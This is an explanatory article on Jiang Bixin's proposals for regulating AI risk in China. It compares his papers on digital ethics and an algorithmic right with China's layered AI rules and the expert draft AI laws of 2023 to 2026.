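# Jiang Bixin's proposals for legal regulation of artificial intelligence risk in China

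## Jiang Bixin's career and how China makes rules for AI

Jiang Bixin (江必新), born in Hubei province in September 1956, is a Chinese jurist who spent most of his career as a judge and then helped revise national laws. His field is administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do and how people can challenge them. In 2024, after leaving the legislature, he published papers with co-authors on how law and ethics should deal with digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). China had no single AI law then, and still had none by mid-2026. It regulates AI through a growing collection of narrower rules, and what each rule can do depends a good deal on the kind of document that contains it.

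### From the administrative bench to the legislature

Jiang joined the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, in 1985 as an assistant judge. Three years later he moved to its administrative tribunal, which hears disputes between citizens or companies and government bodies. He became the tribunal's deputy chief in 1995, and later headed both the tribunal and the office of the State Compensation Committee, which handles claims by people wrongfully harmed by state bodies. In December 2002 he became vice president of the court. He was president of the high court of Hunan province from 2004 to 2007. He then returned to the Supreme People's Court as vice president and held that post until April 2020.

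These dates come from an unsigned online biography, *Jiang Bixin*, which relies mostly on notices in Chinese state media. China Justice Observer's *Judge Jiang Bixin(江必新)of China's Supreme People's Court*, a short profile from his time at the court, confirms the vice presidency and his doctorate in constitutional and administrative law from Peking University, and lists him as a member of the court's judicial committee.

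Jiang's work on administrative cases is the part of his career most relevant to regulation. A judge in such cases asks whether an agency had legal authority to act, whether it followed the right procedure, and what it owes if it did not. Regulating AI through government agencies raises the same questions. However, his degrees and posts are all in law, and he is not an authority on how AI systems work or which of their risks are most serious.

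His last public post was as a vice chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. The online biography dates this to 2018–2023, the full term of the 13th Congress, which would overlap with his final two years at the court. The official gazette containing the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), the Personal Information Protection Law, shows him serving in the post in April and August 2021.

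### What the committee does to a bill

The full NPC meets for around ten days a year. For the rest of the year its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, acts as the legislature and passes most national laws. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature, the Standing Committee normally reviews a bill at three separate sessions before voting. Between sessions the Constitution and Law Committee works with the legislature's professional staff to collect comments from various sources, now usually including the public. It then returns a revised draft with a document explaining the main changes.

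The Chinese name for this step is "unified deliberation". Only the Constitution and Law Committee may propose amendments to every bill on the agenda, since the other NPC committees each cover a subject, such as the economy or the environment. It does the same job when a bill goes to the full NPC, where, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026), it works from the opinions of the delegations and the other committees. Since 2018 it has also had duties in checking legislation against the constitution. Cao (2023), in *Voice of the people heard loud and clear*, reported on a draft amendment to the Legislation Law that called for the committee to submit its opinions after reviewing draft laws.

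Jiang presented the committee's reports on the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, at its second and third reviews. Under the first draft, a company could have its liability reduced or cancelled if it proved that it was not at fault, which left open whether a blameless company might still owe something. In April 2021 the committee recommended a clearer rule, under which a company must pay compensation if it cannot prove that it was not at fault. The same report proposed a clause requiring the national cyberspace regulator to coordinate special rules and standards for facial recognition, AI and other new technologies. In August the committee added a ban on using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, and it asked for separate rules for small firms to lower their compliance costs. The Standing Committee passed the law on August 20, 2021, ten months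 after the first review, which was about average for bills of that period, according to NPC Observer.

Jiang delivered these reports on the committee's behalf, so they do not show which changes he personally wanted. The committee also takes account of the Communist Party leadership's views as it redrafts, and NPC Observer considers the Standing Committee unlikely to depart from what the leadership has decided. Still, the post gave Jiang close experience of turning complaints about a technology into the wording of a law.

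Jiang's later articles, by contrast, are academic work that no agency has to follow, and they are not a sign of what the government intends. They include *论数字伦理体系的建构* (2024) ("On the construction of a digital ethical system"), written with Liu Zhuoquan, and *以习近平法治思想引领数字中国建设* (2024), written with Wang Xin, on law for the government's "Digital China" programme. Both articles list Hunan University Law School as the authors' affiliation. As a former vice chair, Jiang may well have more influence than most law professors.

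### The ladder of Chinese rules

Chinese rules come in ranks, four of which matter for AI. A lower-ranking rule may fill in the details of a higher one but may not contradict it. The legislature's staff review the validity of lower-ranking legislation that other bodies file with the legislature.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Role in AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The NPC or its Standing Committee | General laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |
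| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Can supplement the statutes, for instance on when firms may use personal data |
| Ministry measure | A ministry or agency, alone or with others | Most of the rules written specifically for AI |
| Technical standard | The national standards administration | Technical detail, such as how to label AI-generated content |

Most of China's AI rulemaking happens near the bottom of its legal hierarchy. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, describes the AI framework as three layers: general statutes, administrative measures and technical standards. It does not treat State Council regulations as a separate layer. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the main author of the administrative measures.

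Standards are harder to classify than the table suggests. China divides its national standards into mandatory ones, coded GB, which bind companies in specified areas, and recommended ones, coded GB/T, which are not binding. But regulators consult the recommended standards when they judge whether a company has complied with the law, so a careful company will often treat them as binding. The standards administration issued 27 AI-related national standards in 2025.

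Rank matters, for example, when a company trains an AI model on people's personal data without a lawful reason. Under Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can punish a serious violation with a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, suspend the business, and bar the responsible managers from senior posts for a time. The legislature set the limits on fines in the statute. Article 62 directs the cyberspace regulator to have special rules for AI written, but doesn't let it set a new scale of fines. A company that breaks one of those rules can be fined under Article 66 only if it has also broken the statute.

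If the regulator wanted to treat AI training more leniently, it would be limited by Article 13, which lists the grounds on which a company may process personal data. These include the person's consent, the needs of a contract, and reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public. The list ends with "other circumstances" provided for in statutes or State Council regulations. A ministry measure is neither, so the regulator would have to persuade the State Council or the legislature to add a ground for AI training. Anyone proposing AI rules that would change existing rights or create heavy penalties therefore has to state, or at least imply, which rank of rule is needed.

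### Risk tiering, ethics review and liability

Three ideas recur in Chinese debates about what AI rules should contain. One is risk tiering, which means sorting AI systems by how much harm they could do and putting heavier duties on the higher tiers. A system that helps run a power grid might face many more duties than a film recommender. This lets regulators concentrate on the dangerous cases without burdening every developer. But the tiers are hard to define, especially for general-purpose models, which one person might use to write a birthday poem and another to help with a medical diagnosis.

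Chinese law already grades duties in a similar way, but by type of data and company rather than by AI system. Under the NPC Standing Committee's 2021 law, companies need a specific purpose and strict safeguards to handle sensitive information such as medical records, biometric data or anything about a child under 14. They must assess the likely impact before using personal data for automated decisions. Very large internet platforms must also set up an independent supervisory body made up mostly of outside members.

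In an ethics review, a committee or authority examines a research project or product against stated ethical standards. A safety assessment estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, distinguishes the two in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), an article on how to organise AI ethics review. He classes ethics review as a form of risk governance, but one that rests on social norms without compulsory force. Reviewers make a moral judgment about whether an innovation is reasonable. He thinks regulators should consider that judgment alongside the results of a safety assessment when they decide what measures to take.

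Zhao also complains that review in China has often been a formality. He attributes this to confusion about its purpose, which leaves reviewers unable to know what to examine or which standard to apply. He would require organisations to set up review committees only in sensitive fields of research. Trial measures in force since March 2026 go further, requiring review by an in-house committee for most AI activities and possibly adding outside experts for certain high-risk ones. The measures make review a legal duty but do not turn the ethical standards into precise rules, and Zhao's worry about empty reviews still applies.

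Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. With AI, it is hard to divide liability among the developer who built a model, the provider who offers it to the public and the user who typed the request. Much depends on who has to prove fault. An ordinary fault rule requires an injured person to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company's own systems. Presumed fault, which the committee recommended in Jiang's April 2021 report, requires the company to show that it was not careless. A stricter rule would make the company pay whether or not it was careless. Presumed fault helps victims without making companies answer for every accident, but the 2021 law applies it only to harm from the handling of personal information. A person who loses money by following a chatbot's bad advice would usually have to rely on another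 law.

### One law or many rules

A comprehensive AI law would be a single national statute governing AI across sectors. China has so far issued separate, narrow rules for particular technologies or uses instead, which Chinese lawyers call the "small-incision" approach.

China regulates AI piecemeal mainly because regulators can issue separate measures quickly. AI changes fast, and lawmakers fear passing a statute that is soon out of date. The Personal Information Protection Law took about three years from the start of drafting in 2018 to its passage in 2021. By contrast, the cyberspace regulator and its partners issued measures on generative AI in 2023, within a year of the technology becoming widely known. Legal 500 also lists measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, content labelling, ethics review and AI companions, all of which took effect between 2022 and July 2026. If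 one of these measures works badly, a regulator can replace it without reopening the others.

The main reason for a comprehensive law is that a statute ranks above ministry rules. It could create serious penalties, change existing laws and settle how developers, providers and users share liability across every sector, none of which a ministry can do alone. It could also give the system one set of definitions. At present, a company with a public chatbot may have to follow the measures on generative AI and also complete a filing under the earlier measures on recommendation algorithms. Depending on its business, it may answer to the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the market regulator and the police. Courts apply general law to fill gaps. In a copyright case over the character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for infringement if it profits from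 the infringement and fails to take reasonable steps to review and manage it. Such rulings are useful, but courts make them case by case, after the harm has occurred.

The 2021 law combined the two approaches. The legislature wrote the general duties, the penalties and the liability rule into the statute and left the special rules for AI to the regulator. A comprehensive AI law could do the same, with a stable core and lower-level measures that change more often. But lawmakers may not yet understand the technology well enough to decide what belongs in the core.

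Delegates to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, proposed AI laws in 2018, 2019 and 2021, but the legislature treated the subject mainly as a research matter. AI legislation then appeared in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it also took the smaller step of adding an article to the Cybersecurity Law, under which the state is to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. The article gives later rules a basis in statute but contains no detailed duties for companies. Legal scholars have written full drafts of an AI law, but these have no legal force. By mid-2026 the legislature had not published a draft of its own.

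## What Jiang has proposed on law, ethics and AI risk

Jiang has co-authored at least three papers on law, ethics and digital technology, published in 2024 and 2025. The first is about ethics, the second is about the legal system that a "Digital China" needs, and the third is about whether people have a distinct right concerning algorithms. In all three, Jiang and his co-authors argue in general terms. The abstracts state many aims but few specific duties, so they show what Jiang wants rules to achieve more clearly than what a company would have to do.

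### The case for digital ethics

The paper most relevant to AI risk is on digital ethics, meaning ethical rules for digital technology, including AI. Jiang and Liu start from the "dual nature" of digital technology and AI, which can both help and harm. For example, a hospital can use face recognition to identify an unconscious patient, and a shop can use it to track customers without their consent. They want a system of ethics that guards against network security and ethical risks, keeps digital society running well, and responds to the strain technology puts on traditional morality.

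This broad idea of risk could cover anything from a data leak to a loss of trust between people. The abstract does not mention the more extreme dangers that some AI researchers worry about, such as losing control of a very capable system.

Jiang and Liu also argue that ethics can make up for the limits of legal norms and conventional governance. Their abstract does not list those limits, but two familiar ones are that legislation is slow, as Jiang knew from his work on the Personal Information Protection Law, and that it tends to set only minimum standards. When the paper came out in 2024, a company could design a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible. China's specific measures on AI companions took effect only in 2026, and an ethical rule against exploiting loneliness could have guided designers earlier.

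However, the weakness of law does not mean ethics would work better. The company in this example makes money from long conversations and may ignore an ethical rule for the same reason it would resist a legal one.

### What the ethical system would contain

Jiang and Liu call for a proper balance in five relationships. They name one in the abstract, the relationship between norms and development. Strict rules may keep useful products off the market, while loose ones may let harmful products spread. The Chinese verb they use, *chuli hao* ("handle well"), is common in policy writing and usually implies that neither side should simply override the other.

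Jiang and Liu also want all affected parties to participate substantively. A company or agency can easily consult people after it has made the important decisions. For a food delivery platform whose algorithm sets the time allowed for each trip, substantive participation would mean asking riders, while engineers can still change the system, whether the times force them to run red lights, rather than just publishing the rules and inviting comments. Jiang and Liu do not explain in the abstract who would speak for a large and scattered group such as riders, or what would happen if the platform rejected their advice.

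Jiang also proposes institutions along the "whole chain" and ethical consideration over the "full cycle" of a technology. The chain probably means the series of people and organisations involved. For a tool that helps diagnose cancer, these might include the hospital that supplied the scans, the developer, the clinic that bought the tool and the doctor who relies on it. The cycle is the life of the tool, from design and testing through use and updates to withdrawal.

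Full-cycle review can catch problems that a single check before launch would miss. A diagnostic tool might work well in the city hospital where its developer tested it but badly in a rural clinic with older scanners. A later update could introduce new errors, and withdrawing the tool could leave a clinic without enough trained staff to read scans. Reviewers would need to assess the risks again at each of these stages.

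The idea dates from at least 2021, when China's national committee on AI governance set out to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI in *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, its ethical norms for AI. The norms cover management, research, supply and use. In 2024, Jiang and Liu applied the idea to digital technology in general. Their term, *kaoliang*, means "consideration" and is weaker than *shencha*, the word for a formal review. A company could arguably meet a requirement of *kaoliang* by having its engineers think about ethics at each stage, without setting up a committee or giving anyone the power to stop the project.

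Jiang and Liu's call to standardise the design of "all relevant elements" might make the duty firmer, though they do not identify those elements in the paper's abstract. A standard could specify what records a developer must keep, which groups it must test a system on, and when an update is large enough to need a new review. Standards would also let outsiders compare companies' work. But companies may treat ethics as a form to fill in, and a standard form may leave out whatever is unusual about a new product.

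### Meta-rules and specific rules

Ethical rules that apply to every digital technology will usually be too vague to settle a particular case, but rules detailed enough to do so will go out of date. Jiang and Liu therefore propose starting from "meta-rules" and building a system that combines abstract rules with concrete ones suited to different periods, subjects, environments and fields.

A meta-rule is, roughly, a rule about how to make or interpret other rules. The abstract contains no examples, but one might be that nobody should impose a serious risk on people who have had no say in it. This would lead to a more specific principle for workplaces, that employers should consult workers before an algorithm starts to manage them. For delivery platforms, the concrete rule might require a trial with riders before any cut in delivery times. If drones later replaced the riders, regulators could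 drop that rule and apply the same meta-rule to people living under the flight paths.

This structure is sensible, and lawyers will recognise it from the relationship between a constitution and ordinary legislation. But it depends heavily on the content of the meta-rules. Jiang and Liu say that the pursuit of goodness, truth and beauty should guide the system. Truth has an obvious use in rules on deepfakes and invented facts, and goodness could support a duty to avoid harm, but it is less clear what beauty would require of a software company. The three ideals are also so general that two reviewers could accept them all and still disagree about almost any real product.

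### Law for a digital China

Jiang's second paper of 2024, written with Wang Xin, is about law rather than ethics. Jiang and Wang discuss how Xi Jinping's doctrine on the rule of law should guide the Digital China programme, which they divide into the digital economy, government, society, ecological civilisation and culture. The abstract does not mention AI separately, so the paper is relevant to AI through the much wider programme.

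They propose a legal system with four parts:

- a complete set of legal norms, meaning the rules themselves;
- efficient implementation, by the agencies and courts that apply the rules;
- strict supervision of the bodies that hold public power;
- strong safeguards, which in Chinese legal writing usually include political leadership, trained staff, money and technology.

Suppose a city government uses an algorithm to look for fraud in welfare claims, and it wrongly flags a disabled woman. Of the four parts, legal norms would determine whether the city may use the algorithm and what it must tell her. Proper implementation would mean an official hears her objection before her payments stop. If the official ignores her, supervision by a court or another state body should correct the mistake. Safeguards would provide the city with staff who understand the system well enough to find the error,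 and the other three parts won't work without them.

The case also shows why an administrative lawyer might care about digital government. Much of the debate on AI regulation concerns what the state should require of companies, but here the state itself uses the technology, and the citizen needs protection from an agency. Jiang spent years judging disputes between citizens and agencies. However, he and Wang do not discuss automated government decisions in the abstract, and the example goes further than their text.

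The four parts follow the Communist Party's 2014 decision on governing by law, matching four of its five components of a "socialist rule of law system". The fifth concerned the Party's internal regulations. Zhou Shangjun (2023), in *习近平法治思想的数字法治观*, had already presented Xi's views on digital law as a single system covering the economy, government, social governance and cyberspace. Jiang and Wang add ecology and culture to the list of fields, while Zhou gives more prominence to global internet governance. Papers in this genre mostly explain and apply the leadership's positions, so it is hard to tell which parts reflect Jiang's own priorities.

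### An algorithmic right

In *算法权利证成研究* (2025), Jiang and Wang Xin argue for an "algorithmic right", which they want to become a statutory right and one of the basic categories of China's AI law.

In the first, they try to show that the right already exists in practice as an independent, emerging right. Chinese legal theorists call a claim an "emerging right" when people have begun to make it, and others to recognise it, before the law names it. Delivery riders who demand to know how a platform calculates their pay might be making such a claim.

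The second stage is theoretical and sets three tests. The concept must be "computable", meaning that it can be expressed formally and modelled. The right must have a legitimate value that society can accept. It must also be lawful, in that the existing legal system can accommodate it.

Computability is the most unusual of these tests. A right to have a human reconsider a refused loan would probably pass, since a bank could program its system to send a refusal to an employee whenever the customer asks. A general right to be treated with respect would be much harder to program. Jiang and Wang believe computability helps prove that the algorithmic right is a distinct concept. This is not obvious, because a right to return goods within seven days is just as easy to express formally and need have nothing to do with algorithms.

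The two stages are also in some tension, because the right has to be new enough to stand alone and familiar enough to fit the legal system. The Personal Information Protection Law already lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. If the algorithmic right only combines such entitlements, it adds a name and perhaps some coherence. If it would let people demand more, the important question is what, and the abstract focuses on justifying the right rather than listing its contents.

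The paper is the closest Jiang comes to discussing a comprehensive AI law, but it does not clearly call for one. The Chinese phrase *rengong zhineng fa* can mean a single AI statute or the whole body of law on AI, and the English abstract uses "AI legal framework". The legislature could create a statutory right by amending an existing law. Mei Xiaying (2025) says more directly in *人工智能立法的基本问题* that the time is not yet fully ripe for a unified AI law.

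### Five questions about AI rules

The table gives Jiang's position on five common questions, as stated in the abstracts of the three papers. The full papers are 12 to 14 pages long and may cover points that the abstracts omit.

| Question | Jiang's position |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Silent; he and Liu want rules that vary by period, subject, environment and field |
| Liability | Silent |
| Safety and ethics review | Ethical consideration over the full cycle, with no named reviewer and no separate safety assessment |
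| A comprehensive AI law | No explicit call for one; he and Wang want an algorithmic right in AI law |
| Room for innovation | A balance between norms and development, with no specific exemptions or trial schemes |

The rules in the first row vary by field, treating medicine differently from education or finance, whereas risk tiering sorts systems by the harm they could do, whatever their field. Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026) propose in *智能之治*, an article on AI and the rule of law, that regulators grade a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

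A hospital might use one program to book appointments and another to set drug doses. A rule for the medical field could give both the same duties, although an error by the second might kill someone. Risk tiering would put the dosing program in a high tier, perhaps alongside the software that controls a car's brakes, and the booking program in a low one. Under rules that vary by period, a regulator might require monthly reports on a new product and relax this after two years without problems, never comparing the product's risk with that of others.

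A regulator could combine the approaches by writing field-specific rules and then setting tiers within each field. But in their abstract, Jiang and Liu do not propose such tiers or say which systems a regulator should inspect first. This is a serious gap in practice, because no agency can examine every digital product with equal care.

Jiang's silence on liability is more surprising, given his background. Ethical review may prevent some injuries, but people will still suffer others and want compensation. His former court has since addressed liability in a 2026 opinion on AI disputes. According to *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"* (Fang Jianzhong, 2026), the opinion divides responsibility among developers, operators and users based on their fault and technical control.

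### Who would enforce the ethics?

Jiang and Liu do not say in their abstract who would be responsible for enforcement. The institutions they propose along the whole chain could include company committees, industry bodies or government agencies. The choice matters because a company committee knows the product well but depends on management. An agency is more independent, but it generally needs legal authority before it can punish anyone.

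Peng Chengxin (2026), in *论数字伦理的法律之治*, holds that digital ethics cannot take effect without legal institutions behind it. Jiang and Liu recommend ethics partly because law has limits. If Peng is right, that reason is weaker, because ethics would depend on law and a slow legislature would delay the ethical rules as well.

A reasonable reply is that a statute can require ethical review and leave the ethical standards to a document that experts revise more often. Only the procedures would then be set by slow-changing law, and they change less than the technology does. Zhao Jingwu's worry about empty reviews would remain.

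Jiang's other two papers suggest further ways to enforce rules, although he does not present them as answers to this problem. The system he and Wang describe in their 2024 paper would rely on state bodies to apply the law and on others to supervise them. The algorithmic right in the 2025 paper might let individuals enforce some duties themselves. A rider with a statutory right to an explanation could sue the platform without waiting for a regulator, though few riders have the time or money to do so.

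### When the aims conflict

A duty to balance norms and development is hard to apply when the two conflict. Suppose a company has built a chatbot for people with depression. Thousands of patients are waiting for a therapist, and the chatbot would probably help many of them now, but six more months of testing might reveal that it gives dangerous replies to a few. Reviewers who follow Jiang and Liu would know to weigh both considerations, but they would still have to decide whether to allow the launch.

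An order of priority would help. Jiang and Liu list goodness before truth and beauty, whereas the usual Chinese phrase puts truth first. If they meant this as a ranking, it might give reviewers some guidance when a comforting falsehood would do a patient good. The abstract does not indicate that they did, and a ranking of ideals would not settle whether to launch early or more safely. Fu and colleagues also want to balance development and security, but they add that rules covering more of a technology's life must state the priority of safety more clearly.

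Substantive participation could help in some disputes, since patients may know better than officials which risks they would accept. But someone would still have to decide if patients desperate for treatment wanted the chatbot at once and the families of people at risk of suicide wanted it delayed.

Administrative lawyers use the proportionality test for such choices, though Jiang does not mention it in the abstracts. A regulator that wanted the six-month delay would have to show that more testing would probably reduce the danger, and that no lighter measure, such as limiting the chatbot to patients already under a doctor's care, would work as well. It would also have to show that the expected benefit justified leaving other patients without help. Reviewers could disagree about the last point, but the company and the patients would know the reasons for the decision and could challenge them.

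## How his proposals compare with the draft AI laws and China's rules, 2023 to 2026

Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a complete draft of an AI law in August 2023, before any of Jiang's three papers appeared. A second group, mostly from law schools, released its own draft in March 2024. Both drafts specify duties, the companies that owe them and the penalties for breach, much of which Jiang leaves for others to settle.

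### Which AI systems carry more duties

The Academy's text, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), relies on a "negative list". A national AI office would choose products and services for the list by their economic importance and by the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered or stole them. Companies would need a permit before developing anything on the list. An applicant would have to be a Chinese entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had qualified staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. A permit holder would have to make sure that people could take over from the system at any time, and apply again if an upgrade or a new group of users changed the risk. Providers of everything else would file basic information and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of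 launch.

The drafters later narrowed the filing duty. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on one draft or the other, explained their choices in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a set of short essays. Zhou, a lead drafter of the Model Law, wrote that version 2.0 would require filing only from providers above a certain number of users, and not from companies that only do research and development. The drafters avoided adding more risk tiers because unclear boundaries would leave companies unsure of their duties and raise their costs.

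The second text, known as the Scholars' Draft, has a category of "critical AI" instead. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, include in it:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many uses, once they reach a certain size and level of use;
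- anything that statutes or State Council regulations add later.

Companies would have to register critical AI but would not generally need a permit for it. They would also have to set up a safety team, name a responsible person, assess the risks at least once a year and prepare for emergencies. Regulators would grade AI in general by its importance and possible harm, and revise the grades as the technology changed.

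If the Model Law's list covered software for balancing a power grid, a company might wait about two months for a permit before starting to build it. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could start at once and would register within seven working days of hearing from the regulator that its product was critical. Requiring a permit can stop a dangerous project before anyone builds it, but it also lets officials veto research they may not understand. If officials forget to list a risky product, it needs only a simple filing.

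The Model Law leaves regulators to draw up its list, and the Scholars' Draft leaves them to set the size at which a foundation model becomes critical. Jiang and Liu, who want rules to vary by period and field, offer no list or threshold either.

### Liability, ethics review and room to experiment

| | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A developer or provider that neglects its duties pays, unless it proves that it was not at fault | A provider that neglects its duties pays; for critical AI, the provider pays unless it proves that it was not at fault |
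| Ethics review | Developers and providers carry it out under national rules | Companies check, in a risk assessment before launch, whether it has taken place |
| Help for innovation | Test schemes with reduced liability; no penalty for listed minor breaches | Test schemes; lighter penalties for firms with working compliance systems; exemptions for research and free open-source AI |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

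Both drafts include presumed fault, which resembles the rule on personal information that Jiang presented to the legislature in 2021 on his committee's behalf. The abstracts of his papers don't extend that rule to AI, so the drafts go much further than he does on liability.

They also deal with a problem specific to AI, which is that one company's app often runs on another company's model. The Scholars' Draft would make the people who build or use the app liable for illegal uses of it. The model's provider would share liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal use and did nothing, and open-source models would be exempt. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a government research institute who helped write the draft, argued in the 2024 essays that lawmakers tend to put liability on service providers, although these companies often have little control over the technology.

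The draft laws contain much less about ethics review. The Model Law refers companies to national regulations, and the Scholars' Draft leaves the detailed rules to a government coordinating body. Neither specifies what reviewers should look for. Jiang and Liu are more ambitious here, proposing meta-rules and ethical consideration over the full cycle, though they are less precise about who must do this. The Model Law does require risk management over a product's whole life, but for safety rather than ethics.

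However, Cheng reported that companies already struggle to separate ethics review from the assessment of large models, and she asked for a single system covering both. Jiang and Liu's full-cycle review could make this problem worse unless it replaced some existing checks.

The Scholars' Draft comes closest to Jiang on individual rights. A person whose interests an AI system may significantly affect could ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it redone with human involvement. If the provider refused, the person could sue. The algorithmic right that Jiang and Wang Xin proposed a year later could plausibly include these rights, although the draft does not group them under one name. Another article would allow government agencies to use AI output only as a reference for their decisions and would require them to act proportionately. A judge in an administrative case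 could apply that article directly, which is harder with the general system of norms and supervision that Jiang and Wang describe.

The Scholars' Draft also covers general-purpose AI. It would require developers to make their systems safe through "value alignment" (methods for keeping a system's behaviour in line with human values) and to report regular safety assessments to the government. Jiang takes no position on this kind of risk.

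### The dispute over tiers and a single law

Some scholars think risk tiers are a mistake. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk, with special provisions for generative AI and large models. Ding Xiaodong (2024), in *人工智能风险的法律规制*, calls this grading unscientific and rigid, and blames the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly. He would regulate AI by its use, applying the rules to whoever uses it or to the product that contains it. Companies supplying AI systems would mostly regulate themselves, except on matters of national security and major public safety. He would also treat public authorities separately from businesses, and leave most commercial harms to tort law, under which courts order compensation after an injury.

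Tort law works reasonably well when a robot vacuum cleaner breaks a vase, but badly when no payment could repair the damage or when victims do not know that AI has harmed them, as when a hiring program rejects applicants because of their age. Ding's approach partly resembles Jiang and Liu's rules for different fields, but Jiang and Liu want ethical thinking to begin well before any harm occurs.

Lawmakers could write tiers into narrow rules or leave them out of a broad law, so whether China needs a dedicated AI law is a separate question. Zhou supports one because the existing AI rules have low legal rank. Zhi Zhenfeng, a scholar at the same academy, said in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that narrow rules should come first, because industries differ so much that a general law could end up containing only empty principles. He would wait to pass a general law until lawmakers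 understood how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules are working. This advice is reasonable, but AI changes so quickly that lawmakers' understanding may never stay current for long.

According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the lead drafters of the two texts, Zhou and Zhang Linghan, have since written an article in *Science* with industry figures, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They called for simpler and more consistent rules, potentially through a consolidated law. They praised China's exemptions for research and open-source models, but suggested more caution with frontier models because people could misuse them to cause extreme harm.

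Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, proposes a dedicated AI law and tries to give it a clearer purpose by basing it on trust. She argues that lawmakers are stuck because they treat efficiency, safety and innovation as competing goals, when all three depend on people trusting the technology and the rules. She proposes high, medium and low risk tiers, with requirements that vary by use within each tier. Developers of high-risk algorithms would have to file them for substantive government review. For medical diagnosis, she would emphasize data security and results that people can understand.

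Trust is a risky target because regulators following Wang would measure it partly through questionnaires, and people may trust a friendly chatbot that gives terrible advice. Her other measures, such as outside testing for discrimination, would matter more in practice because they check whether a system deserves trust.

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, divides the Chinese word for intelligence into *neng*, the ability to do things, and *zhi*, the judgement to understand, explain and correct them. Sun thinks that many current systems have far more ability than judgement, and that the danger depends on the task. A system that cannot explain itself may be fine in a game but dangerous in a court. He would put human judgement before efficiency in justice and education, and require both ability and judgement to meet hard safety limits in medicine and driving. In media and industry, he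 would let efficiency come first, subject to minimum protections.

Sun criticises the EU for classifying AI systems by use and consequence but not maturity. His alternative requires regulators to measure a system's judgement, which he concedes nobody can verify directly. He suggests checking things that can be observed instead, such as whether a medical system can explain its findings and still works on data from other hospitals.

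Jiang and Liu's idea of rules that vary by period and field is closer to Sun's approach than to fixed tiers. Sun adds a reason for the variation and a way to decide when a rule should change. Neither Sun nor Wang cites Jiang, so the resemblance doesn't show influence.

Four institutes at Zhejiang University, one of them headed by Sun, released a third expert draft in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft protects users through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on small firms.

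### What the government has done

In the 2024 essays, Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter of the Scholars' Draft, recalled that the State Council's June 2023 annual plan included preparing a draft AI law for the legislature. More than three years after that plan, the government had still not published a draft, and agencies had continued to issue narrower rules.

The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to train models lawfully and respect intellectual property. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Zhong Yiming's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), said that a court can use the measures to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright. The Copyright Law has no specific provision on AI training. The Scholars' Draft would add one, letting developers train on protected works without permission or payment if the use had a different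 purpose from the original and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, which helps investigators trace a fake video to the tool that produced it. However, Zhong found that plenty of AI content on short-video and livestreaming platforms still had no label.

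On ethics, the official rules now go further than Jiang and Liu's proposals in some ways. China's general measures on science and technology ethics review, issued in 2023, already regulated the whole process of research, according to Han Xuzhi in the same essays. The compulsory committee reviews in force since March 2026 are a stricter duty than the "consideration" Jiang and Liu call for, although Jiang and Liu would involve affected people more. The shared emphasis on the whole process is not evidence of borrowing, because the idea predates their paper.

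The legislature's main contribution so far is the AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025. It appears in the chapter on state support, and AI Safety in China describes it as mainly a policy signal. The article balances norms and development much as Jiang and Liu do, in similarly general terms.

In 2026 officials spoke more often about a broader law. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that Justice Minister He Rong said in March that China would speed up research on AI legislation while guarding against risks and ensuring both development and security. In May the State Council planned to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its plan, asking the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation, with a review only if circumstances allowed.

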